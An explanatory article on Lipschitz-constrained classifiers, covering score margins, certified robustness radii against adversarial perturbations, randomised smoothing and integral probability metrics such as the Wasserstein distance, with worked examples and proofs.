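# Lipschitz constraints on classifiers: margins, adversarial robustness and integral probability metrics

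## What are Lipschitz constants, margins and integral probability metrics?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Most classifiers compute numerical scores and use them to choose the label. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast those scores can change with the input. If the constant is L, moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most L times r. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace this inequality to an 1864 study of Fourier series by the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz.

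Interest in Lipschitz constants for classification began with a security problem. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by making a small, deliberate change to the input, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep neural networks for images. As a preliminary explanation, Szegedy's group treated the network as a chain of operations, bounded how much each one could amplify a change in its input, and found that the bounds were very large. If a classifier has a small, known Lipschitz constant, small changes to the input cannot alter its decision where it scores one class well above the others. The same constant also connects classification to integral probability metrics, which measure how far apart two distributions are by comparing the averages of functions under each.

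### A two-class example on a line

Suppose the input is a single instrument reading, and the label is +1 if a machine is faulty and −1 if it is sound. Half of all machines are faulty. Faulty machines give readings of 3 or 6 with equal probability, and sound machines give 0 or 1 with equal probability. The class-conditional distributions are P, the distribution of readings from faulty machines (the positive class), and Q, the distribution of readings from sound machines (the negative class).

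A score function f maps an input to a number whose sign gives the predicted class. With f(x) = x − 2, the readings 0, 1, 3 and 6 have scores of −2, −1, 1 and 4, so all four predictions are right. The prediction changes at x = 2, which is the decision boundary. With more than two classes, the score function has one output per class, and the largest output determines the predicted class.

A loss assigns a penalty to a score, given the true label. The risk is the average loss over the whole distribution of inputs and labels. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its risk is the error rate. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)) for label y, also penalises correct predictions whose scores are less than 1 away from zero. If the boundary moves to 2.5, so that f(x) = x − 2.5, the error rate stays at zero, but the faulty reading of 3 has a score of 0.5 and a hinge loss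 of 0.5, which makes the hinge risk 0.125.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that alters the predicted class. With the boundary at 2, lowering the reading of 3 by slightly more than 1 changes the class. For many image networks, such perturbations take little computation to find and can be invisible on a display. However, Brau and colleagues note that random noise rarely produces them unless the noise is large.

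### The Lipschitz constant and the choice of norm

Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, defines the Lipschitz constant of a real-valued function as its steepest slope between any two points:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{d(x, x')},$$

where d is the distance between inputs. The function x − 2 has a constant of 1, and 10(x − 2) has a constant of 10. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its constant is at most 1. The rule that maps readings to labels has no finite constant at all, because it jumps from −1 to +1 at the boundary. The phrase "Lipschitz classifier" therefore always refers to the score function.

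A line has only one natural distance, but a change to an image's thousands of coordinates can be measured in several ways, and the Lipschitz constant depends on which is used. The usual measures are the p-norms. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) introduces the p-norms and then defines a separate constant for each choice of input norm and output norm.

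A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. If the score is the sum of these coordinates, raising each one by 0.01 raises the score by 30.72. That change has an $\ell_\infty$ length of 0.01 and an $\ell_2$ length of about 0.55, so the slope is 3,072 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and about 55.4 in the $\ell_2$ norm. These slopes are the Lipschitz constants of the sum in the two norms, and in the $\ell_1$ norm the constant is 1. A claim that a network is 1-Lipschitz therefore means little unless we know which norm it uses.

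For a differentiable function on a convex domain, the $\ell_2$ constant equals the largest length of the gradient, as Luo and colleagues state. We can therefore think of a neural network's constant as the greatest sensitivity of its score at any input, including inputs that no dataset contains. Almost every feed-forward network made of standard layers has a finite constant (attention layers are the main exception), but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. A 1-Lipschitz network is one whose design guarantees a constant of at most 1.

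### Score margin and distance to the boundary

The score margin is the true class's score minus the best other score. With two classes and a single score, it is the label times the score, y f(x), which is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. The distance to the boundary is the length of the smallest input change that alters the predicted class. People often call both quantities the "margin", but they differ, as the example shows for three score functions that share a boundary at 2.

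| Reading | Label | Distance to the boundary | Score margin, f(x) = x − 2 | Score margin, f(x) = 10(x − 2) | Score margin, f(x) = min(x − 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | +1 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 1 |

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 multiplies every score margin by 10 but doesn't change any input's distance to the decision boundary, so the classifier is no harder or easier to attack. A large score margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also known. The constant grows tenfold too, so dividing the margin by it removes the effect of scale. The next section derives a robustness guarantee from this ratio.

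In the last column, the score is capped at 1. The function is still 1-Lipschitz, but at the reading of 6 the score margin is only 1, while the boundary is 4 away. The absolute value of a 1-Lipschitz score is never greater than the distance to the boundary, and it can be smaller because the score may increase more slowly than the distance. The score therefore gives a certified radius, which is a proven lower bound on the distance from a given input to the boundary, but this bound can be loose.

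### Robust accuracy and its two estimates

Ordinary accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share whose label is correct and stays the same under every perturbation of length at most ε. Stability alone is not enough, because a classifier can also be stable around an input that it labels incorrectly.

Computing robust accuracy exactly is usually infeasible. For networks built from ReLU units (which output the larger of zero and their input), a complete check of a single input is an NP-complete problem, and no known method keeps the running time manageable as networks grow. Researchers therefore estimate lower and upper bounds. Certified robust accuracy, the lower bound, is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. Empirical robust accuracy is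 the share that it still labels correctly under a fixed set of attacks, as *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes it. Because untried attacks might succeed, this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which stronger attacks tighten, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains.

The capped score min(x − 2, 1) shows the gap on both sides. At ε = 1.5, the readings 0 and 6 are truly safe and the readings 1 and 3 are not, so robust accuracy is 50%. The score margins certify only the reading of 0, since the margin at 6 is just 1, so certified robust accuracy is 25%. Now suppose that a careless attacker only ever raises readings by 1.5. This flips the prediction at 1 and misses the weakness at 3, which leaves an empirical robust accuracy of 75%. In general, for the same classifier, test inputs and radius:

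certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

The ordering can also be used to check the mathematics and the code. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports attacks on its own certified networks for this purpose, because an empirical figure below the certified one would mean that the certificate was wrong. The empirical figure was higher at every radius tested.

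### Integral probability metrics

Margins and radii belong to one classifier at one input. How well any classifier can do depends on how far apart the classes themselves lie, and that calls for a distance between the distributions P and Q. An integral probability metric (IPM) measures it by searching for a function whose average differs as much as possible between them. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, $\phi$-Divergences and Binary Classification*, give the definition

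$$\gamma_{\mathcal F}(P, Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \left| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q} f(x) \right|,$$

where $\mathcal F$ is a chosen class of functions and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the mean. Some restriction on the class is essential. If $\mathcal F$ contained every function, one could multiply any f with unequal means by 10, then by 100, and the supremum would be infinite for any two distributions that differ at all. It is the same freedom of scale that made raw score margins uninformative.

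Different restrictions give different metrics:

- **1-Wasserstein distance ($W_1$)**: functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1.
- **Total variation**: functions with values between −1 and 1.
- **Dudley metric**: functions whose largest absolute value and Lipschitz constant add up to at most 1.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)**: functions of norm at most 1 in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from a similarity measure between inputs, the kernel.

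Definitions of total variation differ by a factor of 2. The definition in the list above has a maximum value of 2. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, include a factor of ½, which makes the maximum 1, and warn that other authors use twice their definition.

The choice of function class determines whether the metric reflects how far apart the two classes of data lie or only that they differ. The table below first compares the sound readings, 0 and 1, with the faulty readings, 3 and 6. It then repeats the comparison with the faulty readings moved ten units further away. The MMD values use the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$.

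| Metric | Faulty readings at 3 and 6 | Faulty readings at 13 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 4 | 14 |
| Total variation (no factor ½) | 2 | 2 |
| Dudley metric | 1 | 1.71 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 1.11 | 1.14 |

Total variation is already at its maximum in the first column because the two classes have no readings in common. The Dudley metric and this MMD are also bounded. Only $W_1$ rises by the full ten units, because a 1-Lipschitz function can keep increasing with distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure from information theory that is not an IPM, is infinite in both columns. $W_1$ is the natural candidate for a theory of how far an attacker must push an input to move it from one class to the other.

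### The Wasserstein distance as a transport cost

$W_1$ has a second definition that does not mention functions. Think of P and Q as two ways of distributing one unit of mass. A coupling π is a joint distribution that pairs the mass of P with the mass of Q, and so amounts to a plan for moving one onto the other. The cost of a plan is the average distance that the mass travels, and $W_1$ is the cost of the cheapest plan. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem states that the two definitions agree:

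$$W_1(P, Q) = \min_{\pi} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \pi}\, d(x, x') = \max_{\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le 1} \left( \mathbb{E}_{P} f - \mathbb{E}_{Q} f \right).$$

The formula needs no absolute value because −f is 1-Lipschitz whenever f is. One half of the theorem is easy to prove. For any plan and any 1-Lipschitz f, the difference in means equals the average of f(x) − f(x′) over the plan's pairs, and each pair contributes at most d(x, x′), so the difference in means is at most the plan's average distance. The harder half is that the best function and the best plan have the same value. *Functional Analysis* (van Neerven, 2021) proves this for compact spaces. It also gives the practical rule that if one finds a plan and a function with the same value, both are optimal and that value is $W_1$.

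For the readings in the example, moving 3 to 0 and 6 to 1 gives an average distance of (3 + 5)/2 = 4. The function f(x) = x has a mean of 4.5 on the faulty readings and 0.5 on the sound ones, a difference of 4. The two values are equal, so $W_1$ = 4.

Suppose instead that a fault can make a reading either too low or too high, with faulty readings at −2 and 6 and sound readings still at 0 and 1. Moving −2 to 0 and 6 to 1 takes an average distance of (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, while the crossed plan, −2 to 1 and 6 to 0, takes (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. The function f(x) = x now gives a difference in means of only 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. To find a better function, we only need to choose its values at the four readings. Peyré points out that on a line we only need to check the slope between neighbouring points, which leaves three constraints: f can change by at most 2 between −2 and 0, by at most 1 between 0 and 1, and by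 at most 5 between 1 and 6. Setting f to 0 at both sound readings and letting it rise as steeply as allowed on either side gives values of 2 at −2 and 5 at 6. The difference in means is then (2 + 5)/2 − 0 = 3.5, which equals the average distance in the first plan.

That function can also serve as a classifier. Subtracting 1 from it changes neither its Lipschitz constant nor the difference in means, and the scores become 1 and 4 on the faulty readings and −1 on both sound ones. All four predictions are correct, which no single threshold on the reading could achieve. For any pair of classes, the functions we maximise over to compute $W_1$ are exactly those that a 1-Lipschitz classifier may use as its score. Sriperumbudur and colleagues build on this overlap to express IPMs as optimal risks of classifiers.

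## How does a Lipschitz bound turn a margin into a robustness guarantee?

To change a two-class prediction, an attacker must bring the score to zero. If the score function has Lipschitz constant L, the score falls by at most L for each unit that the input moves. If the score is 3, the attacker therefore has to move the input by at least 3/L.

### The certificate for two classes

Let x be the input and let x′ be any input whose score is zero or has the opposite sign. The scores f(x) and f(x′) then differ by at least |f(x)|, and the Lipschitz property limits that difference:

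$$|f(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x')| \le L\, d(x, x').$$

Dividing by L shows that x′ lies at least |f(x)|/L from x. This ratio is the certified radius. *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2021) gives the same argument for L = 1. The argument holds in any norm, provided that L bounds the Lipschitz constant in that norm, and it covers every perturbation shorter than the radius, however the attacker finds it. At exactly the radius, the score can reach zero and leave a tie.

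The guarantee needs only an upper bound on L, and a loose bound still gives a valid, though smaller, radius. A value below L can give a radius that is too large. Computing the exact constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021, *Pay attention to your loss*), so most work on these certificates uses networks whose design fixes the bound in advance. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

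### The certificate for several classes

With several classes, the attacker can lower the true class's score and raise another class's at the same time. How fast the margin can shrink depends on whether the Lipschitz bound L applies to the whole score vector or to each score separately.

Suppose that the whole vector is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, so that moving the input by r moves the vector by at most Lr. Let a be the change in the true class's score and b the change in a rival's. The gap between them shrinks by b − a, and

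$$b - a \le |a| + |b| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,L r.$$

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which becomes an equality when |a| = |b|. The attacker does best by splitting the available change equally between the two scores. Since the bound is the same for every rival, a correct prediction with score margin M(x) has a certified radius of

$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

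Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this result and built a training method on it. During training, they add √2cL to every score except the true class's, so the true class's original score has to exceed the others by at least √2cL, the margin needed to certify a radius of c.

If each score is separately L-Lipschitz, moving the input by a distance r lowers the true class's score by at most Lr and raises a rival's by at most Lr. The margin therefore falls by at most 2Lr, so the certified radius is M(x)/(2L). Serrurier's group uses this version with L = 1, so the radius is half the difference between the two highest scores.

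For example, suppose L = 2 and the scores are 5.0 for the true class and 3.2 and 1.1 for the others. The margin is 1.8.

- **Whole vector 2-Lipschitz:** the certified radius is 1.8/(2√2) ≈ 0.64. At that distance the vector can move by 1.27, which is just enough to lower the top score by 0.9 and raise the second by 0.9, so that both equal 4.1.
- **Each score 2-Lipschitz:** the certified radius is 1.8/4 = 0.45. At that distance each score can change by 0.9, which again produces a tie at 4.1.

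Neither divisor can be made smaller in general. The score vector (x₁, x₂) on the plane is 1-Lipschitz. At the point (3, 1) its margin is 2, and the distance to the boundary x₁ = x₂ is 2/√2 = √2. The scores x₁ and −x₁ are each 1-Lipschitz. At (1, 0) their margin is also 2, but the distance to the boundary x₁ = 0 is only 2/2 = 1.

The separate constraint permits larger margins, which offset its larger divisor. If f is any 1-Lipschitz two-class score and the classes get the scores f and −f, each score is 1-Lipschitz, the margin is 2|f(x)| and the radius is |f(x)|. As a vector, the pair has Lipschitz constant √2, so we must divide both scores by √2 to satisfy the whole-vector constraint. The margin falls to √2|f(x)|, and the radius is again |f(x)|. Serrurier and colleagues therefore caution that the bounds from the two constraints are not directly comparable.

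Brau and colleagues state the certificate for any p-norm, with the same norm used for inputs and scores. The margin's divisor is then $2^{1/q}L$, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. It equals L for the $\ell_1$ norm, √2L for the $\ell_2$ norm and 2L for the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

### A large margin with a small radius

Brau and colleagues compare a 1-Lipschitz network with a ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image network with no Lipschitz constraint. They take one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and plot how each network's score margin changes around it, including along the direction in which the margin initially falls fastest.

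The ResNet-56's margin falls from 10.2 to zero within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07, an average rate of roughly 146 per unit of distance, so the Lipschitz constant of its score vector is at least about 100. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of √2 times that, or about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

The ResNet's prediction changes at a distance of 0.07, so its decision boundary is at most that far away. The 1-Lipschitz network's boundary is proven to be at least 0.24 away. On this image, the 1-Lipschitz network is therefore more robust by a factor of at least about three. We can't tell from one image how often this happens.

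### When the certificate is exact

For a 1-Lipschitz score, the two-class certificate equals the true distance to the boundary only if the score's absolute value equals that distance. The function with this property everywhere is the signed distance function, which gives the distance to the boundary as positive on one side and negative on the other.

In the earlier example with faulty readings at −2 and 6 and sound readings at 0 and 1, the classifier had boundaries at −1 and 2. The signed distance function for these boundaries is f(x) = |x − 0.5| − 1.5. Its scores at −2, 0, 1 and 6 are 1, −1, −1 and 4, and their absolute values equal the distances to the nearest boundary.

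In Euclidean space, the gradient of a signed distance function has length 1 almost everywhere, because moving straight towards the nearest boundary point shortens the distance at a rate of 1. Brau and colleagues also show a partial converse, that a smooth score whose gradient has length 1 on an open set containing the boundary equals the signed distance near it.

An attacker can use the same property to find the best perturbation. Béthune and colleagues observe that the step −f(x)∇f(x) leads straight to the boundary. At the reading of 6, the score is 4 and the slope is 1, so the step is −4 and ends at 2, on the boundary. The guarantee still holds because it already allows for the best possible attack.

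### Why any boundary is available

Béthune and colleagues show that limiting the slope of the score does not rule out complicated decision boundaries or high accuracy. Part of the reason is the rescaling described earlier. If a network g has a finite Lipschitz constant L, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz and classifies every input as g does.

Signed distance functions give a more general proof, which applies even to a classifier that has no score function. Let A be the set of inputs it labels +1 and B the set it labels −1. Assume that both sets are closed, meaning that each contains its limit points. Let D be the set of points equally far from A and B. Define f(x) as the distance from x to D, with a minus sign if x is closer to B than to A. We need to check that f is positive on A and negative on B, and that it never changes faster than the input.

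1. **The signs are right.** A point of A is at distance zero from A and at a positive distance from B, so it does not lie on D and its score is positive. Similarly, every point of B has a negative score.
2. **Two points on the same side.** Let z be the point of D nearest to y. The distance from x to D is at most d(x, z), which is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z). The score at x therefore exceeds the score at y in size by at most d(x, y). Exchanging x and y gives the same limit in the other direction.
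3. **Two points on opposite sides.** The straight line from x to y starts closer to one set and ends closer to the other, so it crosses D at some point z. The scores have opposite signs, and they differ by the sum of the two distances to D. That sum is at most d(x, z) + d(z, y) = d(x, y).

The function f is therefore 1-Lipschitz and reproduces every label. If the two regions touch, the construction still works with their common border as D, except that inputs on the border score zero.

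For several classes, Béthune and colleagues set the score of the class whose region contains x to the distance from x to the nearest border, and all other scores to zero. The resulting vector of scores is 1-Lipschitz, and its margin equals that distance. The general formula divides the margin by √2 times the vector's Lipschitz constant, so it certifies only the distance divided by √2. However, the difference between any two of these scores is also 1-Lipschitz, so dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant of the difference certifies the full distance.

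The proof is about functions and doesn't show that a network can learn one. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to approximate the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a jagged curve refined four times. They trained another to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, with the labels replaced by random ones. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network must have memorised almost all of them. This is evidence that 1-Lipschitz networks are flexible, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on new images, which also depends on the training loss.

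The constraint alone therefore does not force a classifier to be less accurate, nor does it make the classifier robust. If the boundary passes close to an input, any 1-Lipschitz score with that boundary must be small at that input.

### Global and local constants

A classifier with a large Lipschitz constant is not necessarily vulnerable, since rescaling its scores changes the constant without changing its predictions. Even at a fixed scale, the steepest slope may lie far from the input in question.

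The score 100(x − 2), clipped to the range from −1 to 1, has a slope of 100 between 1.99 and 2.01 and is flat everywhere else, so its global Lipschitz constant is 100. At the reading of 6, the score is 1, so this constant certifies a radius of only 0.01, although the boundary is 4 away.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, raised this objection to global constants. They argued that an ideal robust classifier is roughly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, and that the transitions alone would determine its global constant. Their certificate instead uses the slopes within a ball of radius R around the input. For each rival class j, let $m_j$ be the predicted class's score minus the rival's, and let $S_j(R)$ be the steepest slope of that difference anywhere in the ball. The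 decision cannot change under any perturbation of length at most

$$\alpha = \max_{R>0}\, \min\left\{ R,\; \min_{j} \frac{m_j}{S_j(R)} \right\}.$$

If the perturbation is measured in the p-norm, the slope is the q-norm of the gradient, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The proof follows the difference between two scores along the straight line from the original input to the perturbed one. The difference can fall by at most the length of the perturbation times the largest slope along that line. The bound on the slope holds only inside the ball of radius R, so the formula never certifies a radius greater than R. A larger ball raises this cap but may include steeper slopes, so the theorem uses the R that gives the largest certified radius.

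In the capped example, a ball of radius 3.99 around the reading of 6 contains only the flat part of the score. The largest slope there is zero, so only the ball's radius limits the certificate, which is 3.99 instead of 0.01. The original theorem assumes differentiable scores, but the capped score has corners. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends the guarantee to any Lipschitz score, including those of ReLU networks.

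Using differences between scores also removes slopes that cannot affect the decision. A steep function added to every score raises each score's Lipschitz constant but cancels in every difference. Hein and Andriushchenko show that their certificate is exact for linear classifiers, whose score differences have the same gradient everywhere.

How much a local constant helps in practice depends on what it is compared with. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than those obtained from global bounds. Tsuzuku and colleagues separated the sources of looseness in the certificate for a small convolutional network. Each figure below is the factor by which one step shrinks the certificate.

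| Source of looseness | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed upper bound on L instead of the estimated global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant instead of the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local certificate instead of the smallest successful attack | 1.82 | 1.15 |

In the ordinary network, almost all the looseness came from the upper bound on L, and very little from using a global constant. Hein and Andriushchenko's factor of 8 compares computed bounds, so some of it may also come from a loose upper bound. The figures in the table are approximate, because Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the global and local constants from the largest gradients they could find.

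Lipschitz-margin training also raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The new median is slightly larger than 0.97, the median size of the attacks that succeeded against the ordinary network.

A local certificate is harder to compute because it needs an upper bound on the gradient throughout a ball. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such bounds for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. Sampling gradients inside the ball takes less computation but can miss the steepest point, so it gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

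Signed distance functions also avoid the original objection. A classifier can make sharp decisions without sharp transitions in its score. If the score keeps rising with distance from the boundary, a global Lipschitz constant of 1 can certify the full distance to it.

### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate

Randomised smoothing can certify predictions without a Lipschitz bound on the original classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the original classifier.

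Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and let $p_A(x)$ be the probability that the original classifier assigns class A to a noisy copy of x. Averaging over the noise makes this probability vary smoothly with x, even if the original classifier jumps between labels. We apply $\Psi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to turn the probability into a score with a known Lipschitz constant.

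The threshold classifier for machine readings shows why this works. It labels readings above 2 as faulty, so a noisy copy of x receives that label with probability Ψ((x − 2)/σ). Applying $\Psi^{-1}$ to this probability gives (x − 2)/σ, a straight line with slope 1/σ. Brau and colleagues cite a result by Salman and colleagues that no other classifier gives a steeper score, so $\Psi^{-1}(p_A)$ is always 1/σ-Lipschitz.

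If A is the most likely class and B the runner-up, the difference between their transformed scores has a constant of at most 2/σ. This is the earlier case of separately constrained scores, with L = 1/σ, and the certified radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

When the reading is 3 and σ = 1, the probabilities are about 0.841 and 0.159, and their transformed values are 1 and −1. The radius is therefore 1, exactly the distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proposed the same formula for randomised smoothing.

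For a neural network, nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them from a sample of noisy copies of the input. The radius then holds only at a chosen confidence level, and each prediction requires many evaluations of the network. In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) contrast these high-confidence guarantees with the deterministic ones they seek from Lipschitz networks, which need one evaluation per prediction.

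The sample size also limits the radius. If the true probability of class A were p, all n noisy copies would receive class A with probability $p^n$. When they all do, we can rule out at 99.9% confidence only values of p for which $p^n$ is below 0.001. With 100 copies, the lower bound on p is 0.933, so the two-class radius cannot exceed 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit on the radius rises to about 3.8σ, so a thousand times as much computation raises it by a factor of only about 2.5.

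## How does the distance between two classes limit the margin?

A 1-Lipschitz score can have any decision boundary, but the data limit how large its certified radii can be. If a positive and a negative example lie close together, any boundary that separates them must pass near at least one of them. The radius a classifier can guarantee for all its training examples therefore depends on how far apart the classes are. We can measure this separation by the distance between the closest examples of opposite classes or by the average distance in $W_1$, and the two can differ greatly.

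### The Lipschitz classifier

In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (2004), von Luxburg and Bousquet extended large-margin classification to data for which we have only a distance between inputs, such as the edit distance between two strings. Given training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with labels $y_i$, their Lipschitz classifier is a score function that solves

$$\min_f\; \mathrm{Lip}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

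The constraint fixes the scale of the scores. Every training example has a score margin of at least 1, so the two-class certificate gives it a radius of at least 1/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. Von Luxburg and Bousquet call 1/L the margin of the classifier.

Let $X_+$ and $X_-$ be the sets of positive and negative training examples, and let δ be the smallest distance between an example in $X_+$ and one in $X_-$. The smallest possible Lipschitz constant is 2/δ, so the largest possible margin is δ/2.

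1. **No function does better.** At the closest opposite pair, the scores must be at least 1 and at most −1. They differ by at least 2 over a distance of δ, so L ≥ 2/δ.
2. **Some function does this well.** Write d(x, A) for the distance from x to the nearest member of a set A, and define
$$g(x) = \frac{d(x, X_-) - d(x, X_+)}{\delta}.$$
At a positive example, d(x, X₊) is zero and d(x, X₋) is at least δ, so g is at least 1. By the same argument, g is at most −1 at every negative example. The distance to a set is a 1-Lipschitz function, so the numerator changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and g has a constant of at most 2/δ.

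In the machine readings, the faulty examples are at 3 and 6 and the sound ones are at 0 and 1. The closest examples from opposite classes are at 1 and 3, a distance of 2. The smallest Lipschitz constant is 1, and the margin is also 1. The scores g(x) at 0, 1, 3 and 6 are −1.5, −1, 1 and 2.5, and the boundary is at 2.

### The nearest-neighbour rule as a solution

The score g(x) is positive exactly when the training example closest to x is positive, so classifying x by the sign of g(x) is the same as using the nearest-neighbour rule. Von Luxburg and Bousquet point out that this rule maximises a margin, although nobody designed it to do so.

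The problem usually has other solutions, and they need not agree with the nearest-neighbour rule away from the data. Among functions that equal $y_i$ at every training example and have the smallest constant L, the largest is

$$\min_i \left( y_i + L\, d(x, x_i) \right).$$

For the machine readings, this function gives the reading of −2 a score of −1 + 2 = 1 and so classifies that machine as faulty, although its nearest neighbour is the sound reading of 0. The function rises as fast as the constraint allows wherever no example limits it. Von Luxburg and Bousquet show that averaging the largest such function with the smallest one gives the nearest-neighbour decisions. Minimising the Lipschitz constant thus determines the margin at the training examples but not the label of every new input.

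### The Wasserstein bound on the margin

Suppose there are m positive and n negative training examples. Let $P_m$ be the distribution that gives each positive example a weight of 1/m, and let $Q_n$ give each negative example a weight of 1/n. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that the margin of the Lipschitz classifier satisfies

$$\frac{1}{L} \le \frac{W_1(P_m, Q_n)}{2}.$$

The bound follows from the definition of $W_1$ as an integral probability metric:

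1. Let f be any function with $y_i f(x_i) \ge 1$ for every i, and let L be its constant. Its mean is at least 1 under $P_m$ and at most −1 under $Q_n$, so the two means differ by at least 2.
2. The function f/L is 1-Lipschitz, and its means differ by at least 2/L.
3. No 1-Lipschitz function has a difference in means greater than $W_1(P_m, Q_n)$. Therefore 2/L ≤ $W_1(P_m, Q_n)$, and rearranging gives the result.

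Sriperumbudur et al. derive the bound slightly differently, by proving that $2/W_1$ is the smallest Lipschitz constant for which a function's mean scores on the two classes can differ by 2. The Lipschitz classifier must meet a stricter requirement, that every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative example at most −1, so it may need a constant larger than $2/W_1$.

The best margin is δ/2, so the bound is equivalent to δ ≤ $W_1$, where δ is the smallest gap between the classes and $W_1$ is the average transport distance. This follows from the transport definition, because any transport plan moves mass from positive examples to negative ones, and each unit of mass travels at least δ.

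Von Luxburg and Bousquet's theory of the Lipschitz classifier represents each input as a point in a vector space whose norm measures transport cost. The largest margin is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes in this space. Each point in a convex hull is a weighted average of examples, so the largest margin is half the lowest transport cost between any weighting of the positive examples and any weighting of the negative ones. Putting all the weight on the closest opposite pair gives this lowest cost. $W_1(P_m, Q_n)$ is the cost when all examples of a class have equal weight.

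The bound is exact when the optimal transport plan moves every example by the same distance δ. If the positive examples are at 0 and 10 and the negative examples are at 1 and 11, the plan moves each positive example by 1. The gap and $W_1$ are both 1, and the margin is 0.5.

### Why one close pair makes the bound loose

If the second negative example moves from 11 to 20, the closest pair is still 0 and 1, so the smallest Lipschitz constant is still 2 and the margin is still 0.5. The optimal transport plan moves 0 to 1 and 10 to 20, which gives $W_1$ = (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. The upper bound on the margin is therefore 2.75, which is 5.5 times the actual margin.

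The smallest Lipschitz constant that allows the mean scores of the two classes to differ by 2 is 2/5.5 ≈ 0.36. A function with this constant can have scores at 10 and 20 that differ by 3.64, but its scores at 0 and 1 can differ by at most 0.36. The average difference is then 2, although the scores of the close pair differ by much less than the classifier needs.

Moving the negative example from 20 to 200 raises $W_1$ to 95.5 and the bound to 47.75, while the margin stays at 0.5. So no fixed positive multiple of $W_1$ is a lower bound on the margin for all data sets.

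The bound can also become looser as the number of examples grows. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 pairs, each made of one positive and one negative example, with the pairs far from one another. The two examples are 10 apart in 999 of the pairs and 0.1 apart in the last. The close pair barely affects the average, so half of $W_1$ is about 5.0, but that pair alone limits the margin to 0.05. The nearest-neighbour boundary is 5 away from all but two of the 2,000 examples, so the bound is much closer than the margin to a typical example's distance from the boundary.

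Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, object to the global Lipschitz constant for much the same reason as Hein and Andriushchenko: a single pair of points can determine it. They define the slope of f at a point x as the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)|/d(x, x′) over all other points x′, and average these slopes over the data. In the example with 1,000 pairs, if the scores are ±1 and slopes are measured only between training examples, the Lipschitz constant is 20 but the average slope is about 0.22.

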